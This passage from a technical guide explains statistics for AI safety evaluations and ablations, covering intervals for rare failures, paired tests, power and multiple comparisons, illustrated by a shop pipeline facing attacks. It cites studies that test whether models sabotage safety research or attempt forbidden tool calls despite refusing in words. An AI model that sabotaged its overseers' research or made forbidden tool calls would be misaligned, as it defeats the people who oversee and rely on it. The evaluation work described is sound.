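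Real models are less consistent than this, so the distortion will usually be smaller, but little direct evidence of its size exists. In the experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the six judges. It gave all of its own advice answers the same safety verdict, but most of the other judges were almost as uniform, so this is weak evidence of favoritism. In a closer parallel, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that human readers did not consistently find outputs more harmful as attacks were optimized, some of them directly against a judge's scores.

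A judge from another developer reduces the problem but may share the critic's blind spots. The sample that humans review should therefore include replies that the judge called safe, especially from the arm with the critic. The shop can avoid the problem for refunds by counting them in the log.

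## Small test sets, rare failures and zero counts

The confidence intervals so far have run from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. This works well enough when 38% of 200 attacks succeed, but it fails when the success rate is close to zero, as it should be with a good safety filter. If none of the shop's 200 attacks succeeded, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) would give a standard error of zero. The interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though 200 failed attacks don't prove that the pipeline would stop every attack.

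### Intervals for small counts

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few items or a rate near 0 or 1, the distribution is lopsided. The standard error also comes from the same data as the estimate, so a sample that happens to contain too few failures gives a failure rate that is too low and looks too precise.

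In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 test results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

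That failure is mild partly because most of the simulated accuracies were far from 0 and 1. Suppose instead that 1% of attacks succeed and the developers run 100. They will see no successes 37% of the time, and the interval will then contain only zero. As a result, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Three alternatives avoid the collapse:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed share.
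- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would.
- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After k failures in n items, the updated beliefs follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

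| Attacks that succeeded | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 of 200 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 12 of 200 | 2.7% to 9.3% | 3.5% to 10.2% | 3.1% to 10.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. They agree that the usual interval works with thousands of items, but the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large samples, so using them for every sample size avoids having to decide how many items are enough. For a safety claim, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is slightly too narrow, so Clopper–Pearson is also a reasonable choice.

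The choice of statistical method can change a conclusion. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested whether models adapt to a user's state, and counted 6 safety failures in 72 cases with an added orchestration policy and 1 in 72 without it. The usual formula gives a difference of 6.9 percentage points with an interval of 0.01 to 13.9, which just excludes zero. The paper reports an interval built from Wilson limits, which runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points and so includes zero. An exact test gives p = 0.116. The paper doesn't conclude that the policy makes the models less safe or that it doesn't, and seven failures are too few to support either conclusion.

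### The size of safety test sets

Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them further to save compute. They cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts.

If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. The usual normal approximation gives nearly the same interval because the rate is near the middle of the range, so the width is due to the small sample rather than the method. With 20 successes in 40 prompts, the interval widens to 34% to 66%.

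Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments such as ablations, while headline claims should still use the full set. They warn that reviewers may start to accept the subset as sufficient. The subset is often too small even for ablations, because a component's effect is usually smaller than the difference between a defended and an undefended system.

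### When nothing fails

If each attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is approximately

3/n

and statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 attacks it gives 1.5%. (The table's Clopper–Pearson limit is 1.8% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.)

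*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model with no failures on AdvBench could still fail on 0.57% of such prompts, or about one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore support claims about common failures, but claims about rare ones require far more prompts or a different kind of evidence.

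How much a clean result shows also depends on whether the test would have exposed an unsafe system. Kaur recommends running the same test on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and reporting how often the test elicits it. An ablation already includes a similar check, because the arm without the component shows whether the attacks can succeed at all.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test finds no failures, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the failure rate is always zero, even if the model does fail very occasionally.

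In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave four Claude models opportunities to sabotage the research they were assisting, and found no unprompted sabotage by any of them. The evaluation suite has 297 distinct scenarios, according to AISI. If a model commits no sabotage in 297 independent scenarios, the upper bound on its sabotage rate is 1.0%. The true bound is probably higher, because the scenarios combine a limited number of research motivations and methods and so are unlikely to be fully independent.

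### Counting scenarios instead of runs

Suppose a developer tests an agent on 72 scenarios, runs each one ten times and sees no failures. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always agree, the nine repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

Most cases lie in between. The design effect from the earlier discussion of repeated runs, 1 + (K − 1)ρ, gives a rough answer. With ten runs and ρ = 0.5 it is 5.5, so the 720 runs are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every run has the same outcome, and has to either take it from elsewhere, such as the arm without the component, or quote the 4%. The 0.4% bound applies only to the average failure rate on these 72 scenarios.

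*Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) tested three agent systems with 12 families of scenarios, ten variants per family and six arms, for 2,160 runs in total. The variants changed details such as identifiers and values, and all ten variants of a family always had the same outcome within an arm. The paper therefore treats each family, rather than each run, as one observation. If a system has no failures in an arm, the upper bound on its failure rate is 22% with 12 families, compared with 2.5% if the 120 runs were independent.

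Readers often can't tell which unit a developer counted. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses in four cases from 328 prompts. That gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The share of responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but readers can't calculate it. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

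Different items can also be related, for instance when developers write many attacks from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a math test that generates variants of each question from a template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates the 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

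The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. For coding tasks from the same software repository, it was typically only 0.034. If the shop's developers had written their 200 attacks as ten variants of each of 20 templates, the attacks would be worth about 26 independent ones at the first correlation and 153 at the second. (To measure a component effect, they need the correlation of the differences between the arms, which may be lower.)

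Qiu estimated the correlation from a pilot on other questions and widened the interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the math test back to between 93% and 98%. Estimating the correlation from the test itself worked less well when there were few sources. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with ten templates, and the equivalent method for repositories gave 0% when all 40 coding tasks came from one repository.

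### McNemar's test

When two arms run on the same items, only the discordant items, where their outcomes differ, show which arm is better. If the component has no effect, each discordant item is equally likely to favor either arm. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability that the same number of fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the discordant items did.

For the shop's critic, the three possible overlaps from the earlier table give:

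| Succeeded only without critic | Succeeded only with critic | Exact p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 17 | 11 | 0.35 |

The difference is six attacks in every row, but this is a 6–0 split when 6 attacks are discordant and a much more even 17–11 split when 28 are. With five or fewer discordant items, the test can never give p < 0.05, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06. A developer who sees only a few disagreements needs more items, however large the test set already is.

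*PRISM* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the discordant counts for a full ablation of the PRISM system, which retrieves relevant passages from long conversations so that a model can answer questions about them. Peng and colleagues changed one component at a time and compared each version with the standard system on 1,540 questions, and a judge model marked the answers.

| Change to the system | Correct only before | Correct only after | Effect on score (95% interval), in points | p-value |
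| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove paths between related facts | 43 | 43 | 0.00 (−1.17 to 1.23) | 0.957 |
| Remove query-based path costs | 49 | 50 | +0.06 (−1.23 to 1.30) | 0.960 |
| Remove reranking | 76 | 67 | −0.58 (−2.08 to 0.91) | 0.479 |
| Add intent routing | 42 | 46 | +0.26 (−0.91 to 1.43) | 0.711 |

None of the four changes has a significant effect on this score. Peng and colleagues used a slightly less strict version of the test, and the exact version gives a p-value of about 0.50 for reranking.

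In the first row, removing the paths left the candidate passages identical for 1,536 of the 1,540 questions, yet the verdict changed on 86. Nearly all of those changes must have come from run-to-run noise in later steps, even though every model ran at temperature zero.

### How many items an ablation needs

Let d be the share of items that are discordant and δ the component effect, both as fractions. The difference between the arms on one item is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is d − δ², or roughly d when the effect is small. The standard error of the measured effect is then about √(d/n). For 80% power at the usual significance threshold, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Squaring 2.8 gives the approximate number of items:

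n = 7.84 · d / δ²

If 15% of items are discordant, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 470 items, and detecting a 2-point effect takes about 2,900.

| Effect to detect | 7% discordant | 15% discordant | 30% discordant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 220 | 470 | 940 |
| 3 points | 610 | 1,310 | 2,610 |
| 2 points | 1,370 | 2,940 | 5,880 |
| 1 point | 5,490 | 11,760 | 23,520 |

With 14 discordant attacks in 200 (the middle case above), a paired test of the shop's critic requires about 610 attacks to detect a 3-point effect, about half the 1,200 per arm that an unpaired test requires.

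Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect of a finished study. Reranking in PRISM produced 143 discordant questions out of 1,540 (9.3%), so the study had 80% power only for effects of about 2.2 points or more. If the true effect is the observed 0.58 points, detecting it with the same power would take more than 21,000 questions.

The developers must estimate d before the test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests using results on separate development data or from earlier systems. On one reading-comprehension test, pairs of models agreed about as often on the development questions as on the test questions (r = 0.99).

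For designs that don't fit a formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The developers choose a plausible effect and discordant share, generate thousands of artificial datasets, run the planned test on each, and count how often it detects the effect. Simulation is also safer when the formula predicts only a handful of discordant items. If the items share templates, the developers must multiply the required number of items by the design effect.

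Detecting changes in rare failures requires especially large test sets. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per arm in an unpaired, one-sided test. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is 22.6%.

### Small studies exaggerate the effects they detect

Card and colleagues give the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. If researchers ask 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72%, prefer B. The researchers will miss the preference about 70% of the time, and whenever they detect it, they will overstate its size.

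The shop's unpaired comparison has the same problem. With 200 attacks per arm, a true 3-point effect reaches significance only when the measured effect exceeds 5.2 points. Those significant results average about 6.6 points, more than twice the true effect. With 80% power, they would overstate it by only about 13% on average.

So a large, significant effect from a small ablation is less impressive than it looks, particularly if the developers would not have reported a non-significant one. It is also a bad basis for planning, because a team that designs its next test to detect an effect of 6.6 points will use about a fifth of the attacks needed to detect one of 3 points.

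### Showing that a component makes no difference

A non-significant result does not show that a component is useless. The interval for PRISM's reranking stage includes both zero and a loss of 2 points.

The score may also not measure what the component is for. Without reranking, the share of relevant evidence among the top five passages fell by 6.8 points, and the text passed to the answering model rose from 2,023 to 4,108 tokens. Halving the text per question is a good reason to keep the reranker even if accuracy stays the same.

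A test set may also contain few items that need the component being ablated. PRISM's paths between related facts are meant for questions whose evidence is linked only through something the question doesn't mention. Peng and colleagues checked 50 of the 282 questions that require several facts and found only 6% were of this kind. They estimate that such questions make up at most about 3% of the benchmark, too few to affect the overall score. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about how useful the paths would be on harder questions.

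To show that a component makes no important difference, developers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, which is the largest effect they would be willing to ignore. They then calculate a 90% interval for the component effect, and if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, they can conclude at the 5% level that the effect is smaller than the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

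For PRISM's reranking stage, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy is about −1.8 to 0.7 points. This falls within a margin of 2 points, so by that standard removing the stage makes no important difference, but it extends beyond a margin of 1 point, so by that standard the result is inconclusive. The developers need to choose the margin before they see the results and base it on how much harm they would accept, because a wide enough margin makes any component look dispensable.

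A developer who wants to remove a safety filter usually needs only one side of this test, because the concern is that more attacks will succeed. In the shop's test, 12 attacks succeeded with the output filter and 12 without it. Even if these were the same 12 attacks, so that no items were discordant, the filter could still change the outcome of up to 1.5% of attacks by the rule of three. Removing it could therefore raise the attack success rate from 6% to 7.5%.

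Showing equivalence takes a large test set. If the filter truly has no effect and 2% of attacks are discordant because of noise, the shop needs about 1,700 attacks for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within 1 percentage point of zero. If 7% are discordant, it needs about 6,000.

### Choosing items adaptively

Some items are more informative than others. An attack that works on every system, or on none, does nothing to distinguish them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, measures this. Its most common form gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and gives each model an ability θ. The probability that the model responds safely is

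P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item's information is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of passing and the item sharply separates strong models from weak ones. An adaptive test chooses the most informative item for the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 language models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found large savings on some benchmarks, but smaller ones where the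 items discriminated about equally well.

These methods are better suited to ranking models than to measuring a component's effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed 25-item tests, whose typical errors on models left out of the fitting were 0.041 to 0.065, or roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. The tests can therefore sort models that differ widely, but their errors are larger than the 3-point effect the shop is looking for.

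The item parameters also need calibration data from many systems, and even 192 models are few by the standards of human testing. When the researchers split their models into two halves and estimated the parameters separately in each, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other. A statistical correction raised this to 68%.

A filter may also violate the formula's assumption that a safer system becomes safer on all items in a predictable order. If a filter blocks every request about weapons but nothing else, it changes that order, so item difficulties estimated from unfiltered models may no longer apply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use such irregular patterns to detect models that behave unusually well on one category of harm. A developer could use the same check to detect when a short adaptive test is unreliable for a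 filtered arm.

An adaptive test also can't replace a large sample when failures are rare. The rule of three requires items drawn at random from the cases of interest, but an adaptive test deliberately selects unrepresentative ones. Ten well-chosen prompts may predict a model's score on a 300-prompt benchmark, but they can't reveal a failure that none of those 300 prompts would trigger.

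## Many comparisons and selective reporting

A developer who removes eight components in turn and tests each reduced pipeline on three benchmarks makes 24 comparisons with the full pipeline. Suppose none of the components does anything. Each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^24 = 0.71

or 71%. On average, 1.2 of the 24 results would look significant.

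The tests in an ablation table are not independent, because every row on a benchmark uses the same results for the full pipeline. If all arms are equally noisy, this lowers the chance of at least one false positive to about 58%. But it also makes false positives occur together, because a lucky run of the full pipeline on one benchmark tends to make all eight components look useful there.

The 24 tests are a family of comparisons, a set over which the developer wants to control the chance of a false finding.

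### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose the shop's pipeline has grown to eight components, and removing each one in turn gives the invented p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Five are under 0.05. The other columns show each correction's threshold, and "yes" marks the results that stay significant.

| Component removed | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
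| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter | 0.001 | 0.0063, yes | 0.0063, yes | 0.0063, yes |
| Permission check | 0.004 | 0.0063, yes | 0.0071, yes | 0.0125, yes |
| Document search | 0.007 | 0.0063, no | 0.0083, yes | 0.0188, yes |
| Critic stage | 0.011 | 0.0063, no | 0.0100, no | 0.0250, yes |
| Refund limit | 0.040 | 0.0063, no | 0.0125, no | 0.0313, no |
| Conversation memory | 0.060 | 0.0063, no | 0.0167, no | 0.0375, no |
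| Output filter | 0.310 | 0.0063, no | 0.0250, no | 0.0438, no |
| Tone rewriter | 0.740 | 0.0063, no | 0.0500, no | 0.0500, no |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with eight tests the threshold for each is 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive among the eight tests (the familywise error rate) is at most 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

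*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on the Bonferroni correction without weakening its error control. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, 0.05/8. If that result passes, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first failure. If m of the eight components truly do nothing, at most 8 − m results can pass before the procedure reaches the first of them, so the threshold for that one is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m p-values falls below 0.05/m is at most 5%.

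In Holm's example of ten tests, four had no true effect, four had large effects and two had moderate ones. Bonferroni detected both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's method did so 57% of the time. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better". However, Holm's method does not give narrower confidence intervals. For intervals that jointly cover all eight effects, the developers still need Bonferroni's width, 2.73 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

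With eight tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/8. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant, even if some missed their own thresholds. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proved that for independent tests this limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among results declared significant. Later work extended the proof to some kinds of dependence.

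Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 outcomes, where the drop in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095. That drop was one of four significant results under their procedure, but it was not among the three that were significant under the Bonferroni correction.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the false discovery rate for screening, such as testing many factors in a factorial experiment. A few false leads do little harm there, because a further study will check them. They consider familywise control important when a single false positive would make the overall conclusion wrong. By that reasoning, a team running ablations should use Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which components deserve a larger test, and Holm to claim that a particular component works.

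The false discovery rate describes the whole list and guarantees little about any one entry. A developer could exploit this by padding the table. If the shop added eight comparisons with obvious results, such as replacing the main model with a far weaker one on eight metrics, the refund limit would rank 13th of 16. Its threshold would rise to 0.0406, so its p-value of 0.040 would pass. Padding doesn't help under Holm's method, because the eight obvious results pass first and the rest are then tested against their original thresholds.

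### Which tests form the family

With a Bonferroni correction, the critic's p-value of 0.011 is not significant in a table of eight rows but is significant in a table of four, where the threshold is 0.0125. The developers could make it significant by splitting the table across two papers. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* calls this the method's main weakness, because the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests somebody ran. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that correction reduces false positives only by missing more real effects, and that scientists should not be afraid to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

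A Bonferroni correction for 24 comparisons reduces a study's power for each comparison from 80% to 39%. Restoring it to 80% takes about twice as many attacks, which is expensive but feasible.

In one of the weaker objections, a critic compared Bonferroni correction to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Andrew Frane replies that this describes a single overall test. Bonferroni correction identifies which results are significant, and it limits the chance of any false positive even when some of the effects are real.

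Correction is needed because researchers select results after seeing them, so the family should contain every result that could have become the claim, rather than every result in one table or paper. If the developers named the critic in advance as the component they wanted to test, its comparison can be tested alone at the 5% level. If they looked at eight rows and wrote about the most impressive, the family contains all eight comparisons, even if the rows are spread across several papers. If they tried 30 versions of the critic and published one, the family includes all 30.

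A claim that requires every test to pass needs no correction for multiple comparisons. For example, "The filter stops attacks and raises over-refusal by less than 2 points" is true only if both halves are true, so the developers can test each half at the 5% level and require both to pass. When the developers are looking for harm, correction can work against safety, because a stricter threshold makes it harder to show that a filter blocks honest customers. A vendor should not be able to dismiss a rise in over-refusal because it is no longer significant after correction for 24 tests.

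The most practical way to limit the loss of power is to plan a few primary comparisons. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they favor the method. Developers can still explore other comparisons, as long as they label them as exploratory and do not present the p-values as confirmation.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose replacing correction with a hierarchical model. It treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If each measured effect has standard error s, the model's estimate is

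μ + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (measured effect − μ)

so noisy estimates move toward the average. Suppose the shop measures its input filter against eight kinds of attack. With an average effect of 3 points, s = 1.9 and τ = 1.5, a measured effect of 7 points becomes 4.5. Corrections leave the estimate at 7 and widen the interval around it, while the model also counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest result.

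Gelman and colleagues used data from eight sites of a program for premature babies. Seven sites showed a significant effect without correction, five with Bonferroni and six with Benjamini–Hochberg. Pooling makes sense there because every site ran the same program. It also suits one filter tested against many kinds of attack, but it is harder to justify for a permission check and a tone rewriter, which have little in common. Three benchmarks also provide very little information about τ, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms (2022)* recommends the hierarchical approach but calls the issue of multiple Bayesian comparisons "still unclear".

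Gelman and colleagues also see little point in guarding against false positives, because an effect is rarely exactly zero. That may be true of social programs, but software components can have almost no effect. In the PRISM ablation, for example, the paths between related facts had almost none.

### Mind the GAP

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refrain from carrying them out with tools. Six models received 84 prompts requesting forbidden actions, under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that instructed the model to verify that an action was authorized, and one that encouraged tool use. The main outcome was the share of interactions in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

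Comparing the system prompts in pairs for each model gives 18 planned comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/18 = 0.0028. All 18 had p-values below 0.05, and 16 were below 0.0028. The other two compared the tool-encouraging prompt with the neutral one, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (74% against 80%, p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (25% against 30%, p = 0.017). Holm's method would have counted both as significant, because its thresholds for the two largest p-values are 0.025 and 0.05 once the other 16 have passed.

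The choice of correction matters less here than how the runs are counted. Each prompt ran nine times per model and system prompt (three repetitions in each of three monitoring modes), and the tests treated all the results as independent. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that repeated runs make their tests too lenient. When they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, or about 84 results per group, 13 of the 16 findings remained significant, including all six comparisons between the neutral and safety prompts. The three that lost significance were the smallest effects. The tests also ignored that both arms faced the same prompts, which makes them more conservative. Averaging the runs for each prompt and analyzing the 84 differences between arms would have fixed both problems.

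The paper reports a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points, for about 252 results per group and a significance threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.0028, it would be roughly 14 to 18 points. This figure is most useful for interpreting a null result. A governance layer that blocked forbidden calls did not detectably change how often models attempted them, and the largest difference was 4.5 points. Cartagena and Teixeira rightly say they can't rule out a smaller deterrent effect.

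Later analyses were labeled exploratory and were not corrected for multiple comparisons. In one, GPT-5.2 was the only one of six models to behave significantly differently when the request named the tools to use (p = 0.018). If naming tools made no difference to any model, at least one of the six p-values would be that low about 10% of the time.

A result can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons and still be misleading. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools raised its safe share from 21% to 50%, with a p-value of about 10^−32. But most of this gain came from the model making no tool calls, which happened in 35% of interactions, up from 7%. Among interactions with at least one call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%.

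### Comparisons that never reach the table

Readers often can't tell how many comparisons a study made, as they can with Cartagena and Teixeira's 18. Suppose the shop's developers try 20 wordings of the critic's prompt on their 200 attacks and keep the best, but no wording has any effect. If the paired standard error of 1.9 points comes equally from the two arms and the wordings' noise is independent, the best wording will appear to stop 2.5 percentage points more attacks on average. That is close to the 3-point effect in the shop's table. The chance that the best wording shows a statistically significant benefit is about 21%, compared with 2.5% for a single wording, yet the table shows only one comparison.

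Tuning a filter's cutoff on the test attacks also inflates the pipeline's score, as does using those attacks to choose which components to include. Ablations are especially vulnerable because developers usually tune only the full pipeline. Its score then includes luck that the scores of the ablated versions lack, which makes every component look more useful than it is.

Choosing the best random seed also inflates the full pipeline's score. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 1.5 points is typical for coding agents. At that level, a developer who reports the best of five runs for the full pipeline but a single run for each version with a component removed adds an average of 1.7 points to every component's measured effect.

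Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated how such choices add up in small experiments with no true effect:

| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives at the 5% level |
| --- | --- |
| Choose between two outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add more participants if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Report any two of three conditions, or all three | 12.6% |
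| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and used flexibility in data collection and analysis to "find" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). Researchers running ablations have similar freedom when they choose between attack success and over-refusal as the outcome, add attacks after a disappointing result, or drop an arm.

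The multiple comparisons problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. Suppose the critic shows no overall benefit, but the developers notice that fewer refund attacks succeeded. This seems plausible because the critic checks replies against the refund policy, so they test refund attacks and get p = 0.03. If fewer addresses had leaked instead, they would have tested that and had an equally good explanation. They ran only one test and never felt they were fishing, but different data would have led them to other tests that could also have given a significant result.

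Counting the tests that were run isn't enough, as Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*. Gelman had earlier remarked on the irony of co-writing a paper on why multiple comparisons are usually no worry and then spending "lots of time worrying" about them. The two positions are compatible because a hierarchical model can handle all the comparisons in a dataset, but it can't help if the researcher includes only the one that looked interesting.

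### How often the model and prompt change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt alone can change a study's conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social-science tasks, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

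Even without deliberate selection, the error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. (This averages the error rate when the human labels showed no effect with the error rate when they showed one.) A researcher free to choose among all the models and prompts could do much worse:

| Wrong conclusion | Possible with at least one model and prompt |
| --- | --- |
| A significant effect where human labels show none | 94.4% of hypotheses |
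| No significant effect where human labels show one | 98.1% |
| A significant effect in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

With only the seven best models, the first two figures were still 69.7% and 68.1%.

These percentages partly reflect the definition of an error. If human labels give p = 0.06 and a model's labels give p = 0.04, that counts as a wrong conclusion, although the results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold but remained frequent far from it. The study tested models of GPT-4o's generation, and it concerned labeling rather than ablation. But a judge in an ablation also sorts texts into categories that then enter a statistical test, so a developer who can choose the judge and its prompt after seeing the results has a similar freedom.

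Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report the results from every combination they tried. Simmons and colleagues likewise ask authors to report every experimental condition, including the failures. For the shop, the developers could state in one sentence that they tried 20 wordings of the critic's prompt and include a table of the results in an appendix.

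### Preregistration and held-out attacks

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For the critic, the plan would fix the two arms, the primary outcome, the number of attacks and runs, the judge and its prompt, the rules for excluding failed runs, and the statistical test. This closes off most forking paths, because the developers can no longer switch to refund attacks after seeing the results. *False-Positive Citations* (2018), by Simmons and colleagues, names preregistration as especially important to the integrity of experimental psychology.

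Preregistration is harder to enforce for AI pipelines than for psychology experiments. A psychologist can't easily recruit 500 people in secret, but a developer can run a public benchmark in an afternoon and then "preregister" a result already seen. Gelman and Loken say that preregistration would be close to meaningless for public data that researchers already know well, and the same applies to popular benchmarks. A vague plan also lets developers choose their measure of success after seeing the results. If the plan is only that the critic will "improve safety", they could count a improvement in either attack success or leaked records. Even a precise plan can commit developers to using a biased judge.

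A held-out set is a group of attacks that the developers don't touch until they have finished building and tuning the pipeline. It removes the advantage of choosing the best of 20 wordings, because luck on the old attacks doesn't carry over to new ones. All variants of a template have to be on the same side of the split, or the held-out attacks will be partly familiar. Splitting a small test set also makes the estimates less precise. If the shop used only half of its 200 attacks, its standard error for the critic's effect would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

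Each reuse of a held-out set weakens the protection it provides. Suppose the developers test 20 useless changes on the same held-out attacks and adopt any that shows a significant benefit. If the tests are independent, the chance of adopting at least one is about 40%. Choosing changes this way amounts to tuning on the held-out set. Even with fresh attacks, testing eight components still involves eight comparisons, and the developers can still publish only the best one.

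The two methods work better together. The developers can explore freely on the old attacks, then freeze the pipeline, write down one comparison and run it once on attacks nobody has used. Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who did this after finding a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment. The team estimated from the first result that its replication had more than 99% power, but the replication gave a p-value of 0.59.

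## Whether a critic stage beats spending the same compute another way

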